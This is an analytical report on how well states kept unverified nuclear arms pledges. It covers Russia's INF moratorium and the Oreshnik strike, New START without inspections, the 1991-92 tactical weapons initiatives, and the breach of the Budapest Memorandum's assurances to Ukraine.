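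On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called it an intermediate-range missile but described the strike as a test under combat conditions, and the moratorium covered deployment, not testing. By that reasoning, a state can attack a city with a missile without breaking a promise not to deploy it. Simon Cleobury, in a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore, suggested that the strike might not have happened if Washington had accepted a mutual moratorium. He also gave Ukraine's use of Western long-range missiles against Russia as a more immediate reason for the strike. Putin's promise left Russia free to develop such missiles, so a mutual ban on deployment alone would not have prevented Russia from building the Oreshnik.

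The Russian foreign ministry announced on 4 August 2025 that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. It cited an American Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks and had been in the Philippines since April 2024. It also cited other American launchers sent to Denmark and Australia for exercises, and plans to station missiles in Germany from 2026. Putin had always made the promise conditional on the United States not deploying such missiles, and the launcher in the Philippines came close to breaching that condition. But three days before the announcement, he had said that the first series-produced Oreshnik was already in service, so Russia had clearly been preparing to deploy it for some time.

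In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August and twice in 2022. They said one missile had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia claimed. If they are right, Russia secretly broke the 1987 treaty, and its later moratorium never covered the missile that caused the dispute.

### New START without data or inspectors

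New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited long-range nuclear forces and gave each side regular information about the other's forces. The table shows the treaty's three limits and the last figures that both governments declared, for September 2022. These numbers come from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), an independent research project, and the legal article *United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*.

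| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic warheads | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

The treaty text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), counts each deployed bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it can carry. Independent estimates usually include all the weapons stored at bomber bases. Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 estimates of more than 1,700 deployed warheads for each country therefore don't imply that either had broken the limit.

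The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how each side checked the other's warhead count. Twice a year, each government declared how many warheads were on the missiles at each base, and it notified the other side when missiles entered or left service. At a base, inspectors received a figure for every deployed missile, then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, the casings that protect the warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year. A government that understated its warheads therefore risked being caught at any inspection.

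Both governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, citing closed airspace and visa problems that it said put its inspectors at a disadvantage, as SIPRI recounts. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its part in the treaty and stopped sending data. Putin demanded that Washington end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks. He later clarified that Russia would still respect the numerical limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

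The United States said the suspension was legally invalid and Russia remained bound by the whole treaty. It responded to the suspension by withholding its own six-monthly data from March 2023 and its notifications from June. It still published its totals for that March, but Russia could now check American warheads no better than the United States could check Russian ones. For the treaty's last three years, both sides relied in practice on a promise and their own intelligence.

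Satellites could still monitor launchers, but warheads sit out of sight under a missile's nose cone. In *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, predicted that each side would become less sure about the other's warheads over time. American reports soon showed this uncertainty. The State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 warheads throughout 2022, but judged that it was probably under the limit at the end of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. For 2024, the department thought that Russia "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of the year, but had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale.

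The finding for 2024 is far from proof that Russia cheated. Russia was one warhead below the limit at its last declaration, so a single submarine returning from maintenance with loaded missiles could have put it over. The State Department did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American security. Russian officials could have eased the concern by sharing a few figures, but in December 2024 they repeated their promise to keep the limits and declined to discuss the matter.

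The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the United States reached its estimate without inspectors, which suggests that it can learn a good deal from satellites and other intelligence. But each estimate had to start from the last declared figures, which were more than two years old by the end of 2024. The evidence suggests that Russia kept the limits on launchers, but nobody can say whether it kept the limit on warheads throughout.

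### After New START expired

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, without verification. Donald Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", then told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump never formally answered the offer. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but American officials did not confirm this. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one.

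The next day Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary who also accused China of testing, announced "the end of US unilateral restraint" (Hansler and Atwood, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). The phrase was odd, because the limits had applied equally to Russia and American officials thought Russia had broadly kept them. He had stronger objections to the treaty itself, which left out Russia's tactical nuclear weapons and did nothing about China's growing arsenal. *No Extension of the New START Treaty* (Schneider, 2026) also defended Trump's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* reports that some members of Congress urged mutual observance of the limits, while others were more worried about Russia's record of noncompliance.

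Supporters of Putin's offer argued that the United States gained more from limits on Russia than it lost by accepting limits itself. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if Washington ignored the proposal and began its own expansion. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and up to 400 to its land-based missiles over a longer period. It could also load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, and up to about 800 in all if it brought more from central storage. Russia could also load hundreds of weapons onto its bombers. If both countries used all their spare capacity,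 their deployed arsenals could each nearly double.

The Federation notes that both governments had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. This helps to explain why the limits could hold after inspections ended, much as the SALT II ceilings had held while they suited both sides. The limits now appeal less to Washington because some officials want enough weapons to deter China as well as Russia.

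On 11 February 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep respecting the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. American officials made no matching promise and denied that any informal deal existed. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper, reported that in July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said the United States had not officially announced an increase in warheads but was ready to use its reserves and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role.

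The United States has taken some steps toward exceeding New START's limits. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to reopen launch tubes on missile submarines after 1 March 2026. The Navy had disabled four tubes on each submarine to comply with the treaty, and reopening them will probably take months or years. Neither government has resumed the treaty's declarations. A large expansion would probably be detected eventually, but either side could add warheads to its existing missiles without outsiders noticing. Russia has made its promise conditional on American restraint, which it cannot fully verify.

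Talks on a replacement have barely begun. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In September Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Moscow-led military alliance, formally regretted that Russia and the United States had not preserved the New START limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Eight days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to discuss nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*,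 2026).

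## The 1991 and 1992 promises to withdraw tactical nuclear weapons

No treaty has limited the number of tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for battlefield or regional use. They include artillery shells, land mines, bombs for fighter aircraft, and warheads for short-range, naval and air-defence missiles. Between September 1991 and January 1992, the American, Soviet and Russian presidents promised in a series of speeches to withdraw most of these weapons and destroy a large share. These promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, are the largest case of reciprocal unilateral measures, and no inspector checked the results.

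### Four speeches in four months

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup collapsed within three days, but Washington had been unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces. Tactical weapons caused the most worry because they were small, easy to move and spread across republics that might soon be independent. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, by Sokov and Potter, reports that an armed opposition movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize nuclear weapons.

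A treaty would have come too late, since the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. A treaty on tactical weapons would probably have been harder, because the guns and aircraft that deliver them also deliver conventional shells and bombs. Negotiators would have had to count warheads inside guarded stores rather than limit launchers as they had in SALT.

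President George H. W. Bush announced the American measures on television on 27 September 1991. According to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018), he was ready to carry out nearly all of them whatever Moscow did. He telephoned Gorbachev beforehand to explain them and ask for his reaction. Bidgood and Revill think this personal approach may have helped. By contrast, Gorbachev had written to Ronald Reagan only a day before publicly announcing his testing moratorium in 1985, and American officials had taken the moratorium for propaganda.

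On 5 October an American team landed in Moscow to press for a positive reply. Soon afterward, the Soviet foreign ministry gave the team's leader the text of a speech that Gorbachev would deliver that evening. It matched most of what Bush had asked for. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. Bush spoke again on 28 January 1992, but only about long-range forces. He stopped production of the Peacekeeper missile and capped the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft. The next day Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed Gorbachev's promises and put numbers on several of them.

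| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground forces: artillery shells, short-range missile warheads, mines | Destroy all | Destroy all | Confirmed |
| Ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
| Air-defence missiles | No promise | Store the warheads, destroy a portion | Destroy half |
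| Air force bombs and short-range missiles | Cancel a new missile, keep the bombs | Store them if the United States does the same | Destroy half, store the rest if the United States does the same |

Later in October 1991 NATO announced a large cut in the American bombs it kept in Europe. Press reports put the reduction at half, from about 1,400 to 700.

Without an agreed text, even specialists differ over what the presidents promised. Sokov and Potter write that Bush pledged to cut the stock of bombs by about two-thirds and that Gorbachev proposed a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. Koch's detailed summary of the speeches includes neither the pledge nor the proposal.

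### Weapons that their owners were ready to lose

The American armed forces already wanted to get rid of some of these weapons. A study for General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become so accurate. Civilian officials at the Pentagon, including Paul Wolfowitz, opposed getting rid of them. In July 1990 NATO had called for the removal of short-range nuclear artillery from Europe under an agreement with Moscow, and Bush had already cancelled the replacements for the ageing shells and missiles there. He also wanted to save money, as the budget deficit was about $200 billion.

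Many senior officials in Moscow doubted that the American offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. The prospect of saving money may have helped. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet memorandum of 16 October 1991 estimating that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Koch suggests that another motive for destroying the ground-based weapons was to get Ukraine and other republics to hand over warheads, which they might have refused to do if the warheads would simply enlarge Russia's arsenal.

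The promises were not very deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, because both governments had less and less use for the weapons they were giving up. Corin reports that Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that Russia would have scrapped the weapons as obsolete in any case. He may be right about the eventual total, but in late 1991 it mattered a great deal whether thousands of portable warheads left the other republics within months or over ten years.

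### What the United States did

American forces removed about 1,000 nuclear artillery shells and 700 warheads for the Lance short-range missile from Europe. The United States destroyed all of these, along with another 400 shells and Lance warheads stored at home. It also took every tactical nuclear weapon off its surface ships and attack submarines, destroyed about half of the naval stock and put the rest in storage. The withdrawals were complete in 1992, but the destruction took until 2003, five years longer than planned, mainly because money and dismantling capacity were limited.

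According to Koch, the total American stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994, the fastest large reduction in the country's history. She credits much of this to the initiatives. But the total includes long-range weapons, and the 2,100 or so shells and Lance warheads account for only about a fifth of the reduction.

Outsiders can't fully audit even the American side. Corin notes that the United States had reportedly pledged to eliminate 850 Lance warheads, but official documents showed that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997. The discrepancy suggests that outsiders started with the wrong figure, not that Washington held anything back. Nobody has produced evidence that the United States broke its 1991 promises.

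### What Russia did

Collecting the Soviet weapons was the most urgent task, and it went well. The Soviet military had begun moving tactical warheads out of most republics before Bush spoke. On 21 December 1991 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which still had many of the warheads, promised to send theirs to Russia by 1 July 1992. All three did so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The newly independent governments could see the weapons leave, so the evidence for this withdrawal does not come only from Moscow.

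Russia has published much less about what it destroyed. The two governments had agreed to send each other progress reports. The early ones were detailed, but Russia's grew less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. From 1997 the two sides reported their reductions as percentages in a NATO-Russia forum, but that also ended after NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999.

Russian officials have since made claims that are hard to reconcile. In 2000 Russia told a conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty that it had "fully and consistently implemented" its initiatives. In April 2004 it said that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent but that the work was only "almost complete", because work on ground-force warheads was unfinished. Six months later the foreign ministry called the initiatives a gesture of goodwill and not an obligation. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, whose directorate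 guards Russia's warheads, said that the ground-force weapons were gone. He put the other cuts at 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in the missile defence troops and 30 percent on nuclear submarines.

These percentages mean little without a starting figure, and Russia has never published one. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. A cut of 75 percent would have left 3,000 weapons on the lowest estimate and about 5,400 on the highest. By Verkhovtsev's figures, the ground forces lost all their weapons, no other service lost more than 60 percent, and the total fell by 75 percent. This is possible only if ground-force weapons made up at least three-eighths of the original arsenal, which is quite plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

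### The American complaint

In June 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had failed to say publicly whether it had eliminated its nuclear artillery shells, mines, air-defence warheads and naval aircraft weapons. The complaint concerned missing information more than any proven breach. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to eliminate all the artillery shells and mines, but only part of the air-defence and naval stocks. The department's 2017 compliance report did not repeat these concerns, according to the Arms Control Association, but the 2023 edition still had a section on the initiatives (U.S. Department of State, 2023).

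Russia has replied both that it did what it promised and that it had no obligation to do so. Sokov and Potter accept that it probably did finish, around 2006 or 2007, two or three years after declaring itself no longer bound. If so, it may have continued because the old warheads were wearing out. Moscow also complained about American conduct, and in June 2005 it refused further talks on tactical weapons until the United States removed its bombs from Europe, although Bush had never promised to remove them all.

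Another disagreement concerns where the surviving weapons are. American officials took "central storage" to mean sites far from the bases where ships and aircraft operate. Russia took it to mean any store run by Verkhovtsev's directorate, even one inside a naval base. By that definition, Russia could move a warhead from a submarine to a bunker near the pier and count it as withdrawn. A negotiated text would probably have defined the term. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia could put the weapons back on its vessels "if necessary". Bush had left himself a similar option by promising only that ships would not carry tactical weapons under normal circumstances.

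Satellite images cannot settle any of this, because they don't show what is inside the storage sites and because nearly all of Russia's tactical launchers also fire conventional weapons. To settle it, Russia would have to open its storage sites or its records, which it has never agreed to do for tactical warheads.

Whatever Russia had destroyed by 2007, its ground forces appear to have a nuclear role again, which is a separate issue from the 2005 complaint. Russia's Iskander, a short-range missile launched from a truck, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In May 2024 the Russian defence ministry announced that Iskander crews had practised collecting and loading "special" training munitions during a tactical nuclear exercise. Gorbachev promised to eliminate warheads for tactical missiles but said nothing about building new ones later. The renewed role defeats the purpose of his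 promise, though Russia could argue that it is consistent with the wording.

### How many weapons Russia kept

Estimates of Russia's remaining tactical arsenal have varied widely. Corin cites one of 3,590 weapons in 2001, and Sokov and Potter cite one of 1,000 active weapons in 2012. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, put the number at "up to 2,000" in March 2026. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate about 1,794 but say they do not have much confidence in the figure. The same group had earlier estimated 1,477, a figure quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The group raised its estimate largely because Strategic Command had published a total, not because anyone had observed Russia adding 300 warheads.

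Kristensen and colleagues warn that analysts in this field often cite one another in a circle. Much of their information comes from the American military, which tends to prefer worst-case figures. In 2020 Strategic Command predicted a significant increase in Russian tactical weapons, which has not happened so far.

Even the high estimates are a small fraction of the Soviet total, so there is no serious doubt that Russia made very large cuts. The combined American and Russian reduction is less clear. Corin puts it at perhaps 17,000 weapons, while Sokov and Potter say at least 25,000. Much of the gap arises because the size of the original Soviet arsenal is unknown. The estimates for 1991 and 2001 that Corin cites imply an American cut of about 5,500 weapons, and a Soviet and Russian cut of about 11,400 if the arsenal started at 15,000 or about 18,100 if it started at 21,700. The combined total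 is therefore between about 17,000 and 23,600.

### Two insiders' verdicts

Koch worked on arms control in the US government for 25 years, and Sokov took part in the START talks for the Soviet and Russian foreign ministry. Both judge the initiatives a success, but for different reasons.

Koch bases her case on what US officials expected. Those she interviewed had been willing to cut American weapons without any Soviet response, so they saw even incomplete Russian implementation as far better than nothing. By that standard, the initiatives could hardly have failed. They were also judging a policy they had worked on. Koch is less satisfied than they were with the Russian side. She writes that both governments at first treated the promises as firm political commitments, but that Russia apparently no longer does. Many Russian officials reportedly see them as a reminder of a time when their country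 was weak.

Sokov and Potter put more weight on the results. They argue that the initiatives removed more weapons than any treaty has and that the cuts survived later political changes. They cite a Russian statement of February 2018 that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today", made more than thirteen years after Moscow declared it was no longer bound by them. In their view, Russia changes how it describes its promise to suit its political needs, but the weapons stay withdrawn or destroyed.

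The evidence supports Sokov and Potter on the old weapons, because dismantled warheads stay dismantled regardless of later official statements. It gives less support to the hope that the promises would restrain new weapons, because neither government accepted a duty to stay at the lower level. Koch thinks that the conditions of 1991 were unique and that a return to this method is very unlikely. In 2010 the US Senate showed that it preferred verifiable, negotiated cuts in tactical weapons by requiring the president to seek them. Sokov and Potter also doubt that anyone could repeat the large reductions, but they see room for smaller parallel pledges, such as keeping tactical weapons away from the NATO-Russia border.

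### The return of nuclear weapons to sea

Russia has since acted against some of these promises. Yeltsin said in 1992 that Russia would stop making long-range nuclear cruise missiles for ships and submarines and would not develop new types. Russia has since deployed the Kalibr, a sea-launched cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead, and has fired conventionally armed Kalibrs at Ukraine. Yeltsin also ended production of the Blackjack bomber, but Russia has restarted it. In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin called for keeping tactical nuclear forces "on constant alert", though Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that crews normally keep warheads on the launchers. Russia also says it has stationed some tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus since 2023.

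The United States is moving in the same direction. After 1991, it kept its old nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles in storage. According to Sokov and Potter, the Joint Chiefs had proposed eliminating them, but civilians at the Pentagon insisted on keeping a significant number. The Obama administration retired them in 2010 without asking Russia for anything in return.

In 2018 the first Trump administration announced plans for a new nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missile, arguing that it would help counter Russia's larger tactical arsenal and might bring Moscow to negotiate. President Joe Biden's administration tried to cancel the missile in 2022, but Congress kept funding it and in December 2023 ordered the Pentagon to have it ready by 2034. Russia nonetheless still rejects limits on its tactical weapons, which it describes as an offset to NATO's stronger conventional forces.

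Bush's 1991 promise concerned what ships and submarines carry, so developing the missile or storing it on land would not break it. But the Navy intends to put the missile on attack submarines, and if they carry it on routine patrols, the United States will have broken the promise. No treaty prohibits this, and a president could make the change without notifying Moscow.

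## The Budapest Memorandum and the assurances given to Ukraine

After the Soviet tactical warheads left Ukraine in 1992, long-range missiles and bombers remained, and the government in Kyiv wanted something in return for giving them up. It received, among other things, the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

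### The arsenal on Ukrainian soil

After the Soviet collapse, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined, and about 2,500 tactical ones. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), by an American diplomat who worked on the deal, lists 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers. All of these missiles and bombers could reach the United States.

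Ukraine only partly controlled these weapons. Officials in both capitals said a launch required orders from both the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and the Ukrainian president. In autumn 1993 American officials discovered that Ukrainian troops alone guarded the stored warheads, though Russia had removed the firing devices.

Experts still dispute whether Ukraine could have turned the nuclear weapons it inherited into a usable deterrent. Soon after independence, senior rocket officers told Ukrainian ministries what this would take. The warheads lasted 10 to 15 years at most, and Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests. It would have had to build a nuclear infrastructure costing billions of dollars while its economy was shrinking. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, interviewed in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), thinks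 Ukraine could have gained control of the missiles with some effort. But they had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, which made them poorly suited to threatening most targets in Russia.

On the other side, *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* (Soldatenko, 2025) cites historians who think Ukraine's uranium, engineers and missile factories would have mattered more in the long run than who held the launch codes in 1991. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way for Ukraine to deter Russia, and some officials in Washington had agreed. Both sides may be right about different periods, because what Ukraine gave up was not a working deterrent but would have given it a head start on building one.

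Most Ukrainian leaders did not want to keep the weapons. Parliament had declared in 1990 that Ukraine would be free of nuclear weapons, partly because of the Chernobyl disaster and partly to cut the country's military ties to Moscow. But the leaders expected payment and protection in return for giving the weapons up. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would compensate Ukraine for their uranium with fuel for its power stations, and the United States would provide at least $175 million towards scrapping missiles and silos. Russia also agreed privately to write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian energy debts for the tactical warheads it had already taken.

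### Six clauses and one disputed word

American officials built the security part of the deal from promises their government had already made elsewhere. James Baker, secretary of state under President George H. W. Bush, would accept no new obligations. The table follows the text of the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994). The treaty in the title is the Nonproliferation Treaty. The first five clauses bind only Russia, the United States and Britain, while the sixth also binds Ukraine.

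| Clause | Promise | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Helsinki Final Act of 1975 | Russia broke it in 2014 |
| 2 | Do not threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter | UN Charter | Russia broke it in 2014 |
| 3 | Do not use economic coercion to bend Ukraine's sovereign rights to one's own interests | Helsinki Final Act | Disputed |
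| 4 | Seek immediate Security Council help if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression with nuclear weapons | Existing assurances to treaty members | No nuclear attack, though Russia has made nuclear threats |
| 5 | Do not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joins a nuclear power in an attack | Existing assurances to treaty members | Kept so far |
| 6 | Consult if a question arises about these commitments | New | Russia refused in 2014 |

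Clause 4 covers only aggression with nuclear weapons, and Russia can veto any Security Council resolution. If Russia attacked with conventional forces, the United States and Britain were required only to consult.

Ukraine had asked for much more. It drafted a treaty under which the signatories would consult on helping it and impose sanctions on any state that violated its borders. American officials refused because a treaty would have needed Senate approval and neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a military commitment. For the same reason, they used "assurances" in the English text instead of "guarantees", their word for promises to defend NATO allies.

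The Russian and Ukrainian texts say "guarantees". Pifer explains that the English words "guarantees" and "assurances" both translate that way, and that in January 1994 the Russian and Ukrainian delegations confirmed for the record that they understood the word in the weaker sense of "assurances". Soldatenko disagrees, saying that Ukrainian and Russian each have a separate word for "assurances". He also points out that all three texts are equally valid, and that Ukraine's parliament had agreed to join the Nonproliferation Treaty only if it received "security guarantees" in an "international legal document". He thinks the nuclear powers deliberately left the memorandum's legal status vague so that Ukrainian deputies could read it as binding and Washington could deny that it was.

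In its own statement on 4 December 1994, China promised never to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine and recognised the country's territorial integrity. On disputes, it called only for "fair consultations" and did not commit itself to hold any. The nuclear promise added nothing to China's existing commitments, because its no-first-use pledge already ruled out a nuclear attack on a country without nuclear weapons. China has kept that promise. It has abstained when the UN General Assembly voted to condemn Russia's invasion, which its statement left it free to do.

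In December 2009, as the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired, the United States and Russia jointly confirmed that they would keep respecting the assurances to Ukraine. Russia therefore had little basis for later treating the assurances as an outdated commitment from Boris Yeltsin's presidency.

### Crimea and the Russian defence

In late February 2014, after mass protests had driven President Viktor Yanukovych from Kyiv, Russian soldiers without insignia seized airports and other sites in Crimea. Russia at first denied that the soldiers were its own but later admitted it. In March, it annexed Crimea after a referendum held under Russian military control. It then armed and directed militias in eastern Ukraine and covertly sent its own soldiers to fight alongside them.

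Russia has never withdrawn the promise, so the outcome is closest to a secret breach. But the secrecy in Crimea lasted only weeks. For most of the time since, Russia has broken the promise in full view while denying it.

On 4 March 2014 President Vladimir Putin defended Russia's actions by suggesting that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding documents. But a change of government does not normally cancel promises made to a country. Russia also undercut this argument by claiming that its troops in Crimea were acting under existing agreements with Ukraine, which could hardly apply to a newly created state. Russian officials also said they had never promised to force Ukrainians to remain in Ukraine. That does not answer the charge, because the promise concerned what Russia's own army would do.

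In 2016 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, claimed that the memorandum contained only one obligation, not to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. But its first clause is about borders. Russia had joined the other signatories in sending the text to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 7 December 1994*, 1994).

Russia has a stronger case when it says that the memorandum is not a treaty. The US government had said in 2013 that it was "not legally binding". Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014 to support the claim that it is a treaty, and neither Washington nor London publicly objected, but registration does not settle the question. Even if Russia is right, that does not excuse the invasion. Clause 2 restates a ban on force that already bound Russia under the UN Charter, and Russia also recognised Ukraine's borders in a 1997 treaty. When Russia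 invaded in 2022, it claimed self-defence, although Ukraine had not attacked it. The General Assembly voted 100 to 11 to reject the annexation of Crimea, and in March 2022 it voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw.

### What Washington and London did

The new clause on consultation failed its first serious test. On 5 March 2014, the American, British and Ukrainian foreign ministers met in Paris to discuss the memorandum. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Joint statement by Foreign Ministers of UK, US and Ukraine* (2014), the three ministers regretted his absence and warned Russia of political and economic consequences.

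Accounts differ on whether the clause had ever worked before. Soldatenko writes that it helped settle a 2003 dispute between Russia and Ukraine over Tuzla Island, with American diplomats involved. According to other accounts, Ukraine decided not to invoke the memorandum then. Ukraine appealed for consultations several more times after the Paris meeting. In February 2022, days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that three attempts had failed and that he was making a fourth.

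Neither the United States nor Britain attacked Ukraine or recognised Russia's claim to Crimea, so on a literal reading they kept their written promises about force and borders. Their record on consultation is weaker. They consulted in March 2014, but nothing required them to wait for Russia before meeting Ukraine again.

When the Ukrainians asked how Washington would respond to a Russian breach, American diplomats answered, as Pifer recalled in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026), "We're telling you now, we're not sending the 82nd Airborne." They promised orally to do other things but never discussed what. The United States and Britain later imposed sanctions on Russia and trained and armed Ukrainian forces, on a much larger scale after 2022. Budjeryn complained in the interview with Arms Control Today that the two governments did not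 present this help as a duty arising from the memorandum, and that Washington left the talks on eastern Ukraine to France and Germany. A future country weighing a similar offer would have learned more if Washington and London had explicitly given this help to fulfil the 1994 promise.

Belarus, which received the same promises as Ukraine, complained in 2013 that American sanctions broke the economic clause. US officials answered that the sanctions targeted human rights abuses and other illicit activities by the Belarusian government, and that the memorandum was not binding. The first answer was reasonable, since the clause forbids coercion only when a state uses it for its own advantage. The second was careless, because US officials were showing Moscow how lightly Washington regarded the memorandum less than a year before Russia seized Crimea.

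In 2025 the Trump administration pressed Ukraine for a share in its mineral wealth. Modern Diplomacy's *From Budapest to Donbas* (2025), an opinion article, objected that a leaked American peace plan would reward Washington financially. Washington had no duty to give Ukraine aid, so asking for a return on it is hard bargaining and not obviously coercion. The case against Washington is stronger for March 2025, when it briefly suspended military aid after a White House quarrel stopped the two presidents from signing the minerals deal. But American officials said they wanted to push Kyiv towards peace talks, so it is hard to establish that they intended to extract an economic advantage.

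### Why a clear promise did not hold

Ukraine and Russia carried out the nuclear half of the bargain. Ukraine sent warheads to Russia on a monthly schedule while Russia sent back reactor fuel, and either could have stopped if the other did. Ukrainian experts could watch the warheads being dismantled in Russia, which the Russian military considered almost unprecedented. The last warhead left Ukraine by 1 June 1996, the deadline it had promised in a private letter.

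The promise about borders had no such safeguards. Ukraine fulfilled its obligations within two years and then had nothing left to withhold, while Russia had to keep its promise indefinitely. Everybody could see the breach, so better monitoring would have made no difference.

Ukrainian leaders saw the danger. Russia's parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol in 1993, and Budjeryn, in *The Breach*, found in the archives that Ukraine's gravest concern when it disarmed was Russian designs on its borders. Leonid Kuchma, who signed for Ukraine, told Averre that he had trusted Yeltsin and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin. These accounts are compatible because Ukraine feared a future Russian government and asked for protection against it, but lacked the bargaining power to get more than a promise from the government of the day.

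An agreed list of sanctions might have made Putin hesitate in 2014, when the Western response was uncertain, but it seems less likely that it would have stopped him in 2022. Aberystwyth University's *Ukraine peace deal will hinge on security guarantees* (2025) observes that neither sanctions nor large deliveries of weapons have ended the war. A leader who has kept fighting for years despite both would probably have invaded even if he had expected them. A commitment to fight for Ukraine might have deterred him, but no American government was willing to make one. Making the memorandum binding would have added little, since Russia also broke two binding agreements, the UN Charter and its 1997 treaty with Ukraine.

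One can object that Russia's breach of the memorandum has little to do with arms control. A promise to respect a neighbour's borders forbids a state from taking territory it may badly want, whereas most weapons pledges limit only the means a state can use to get what it wants. A nuclear power that breaks an arms pledge can also expect its rival to build the same weapons, a threat that Ukraine could not make. Russia broke the memorandum's clauses on borders and force but has not used nuclear weapons, which gives this objection some support.

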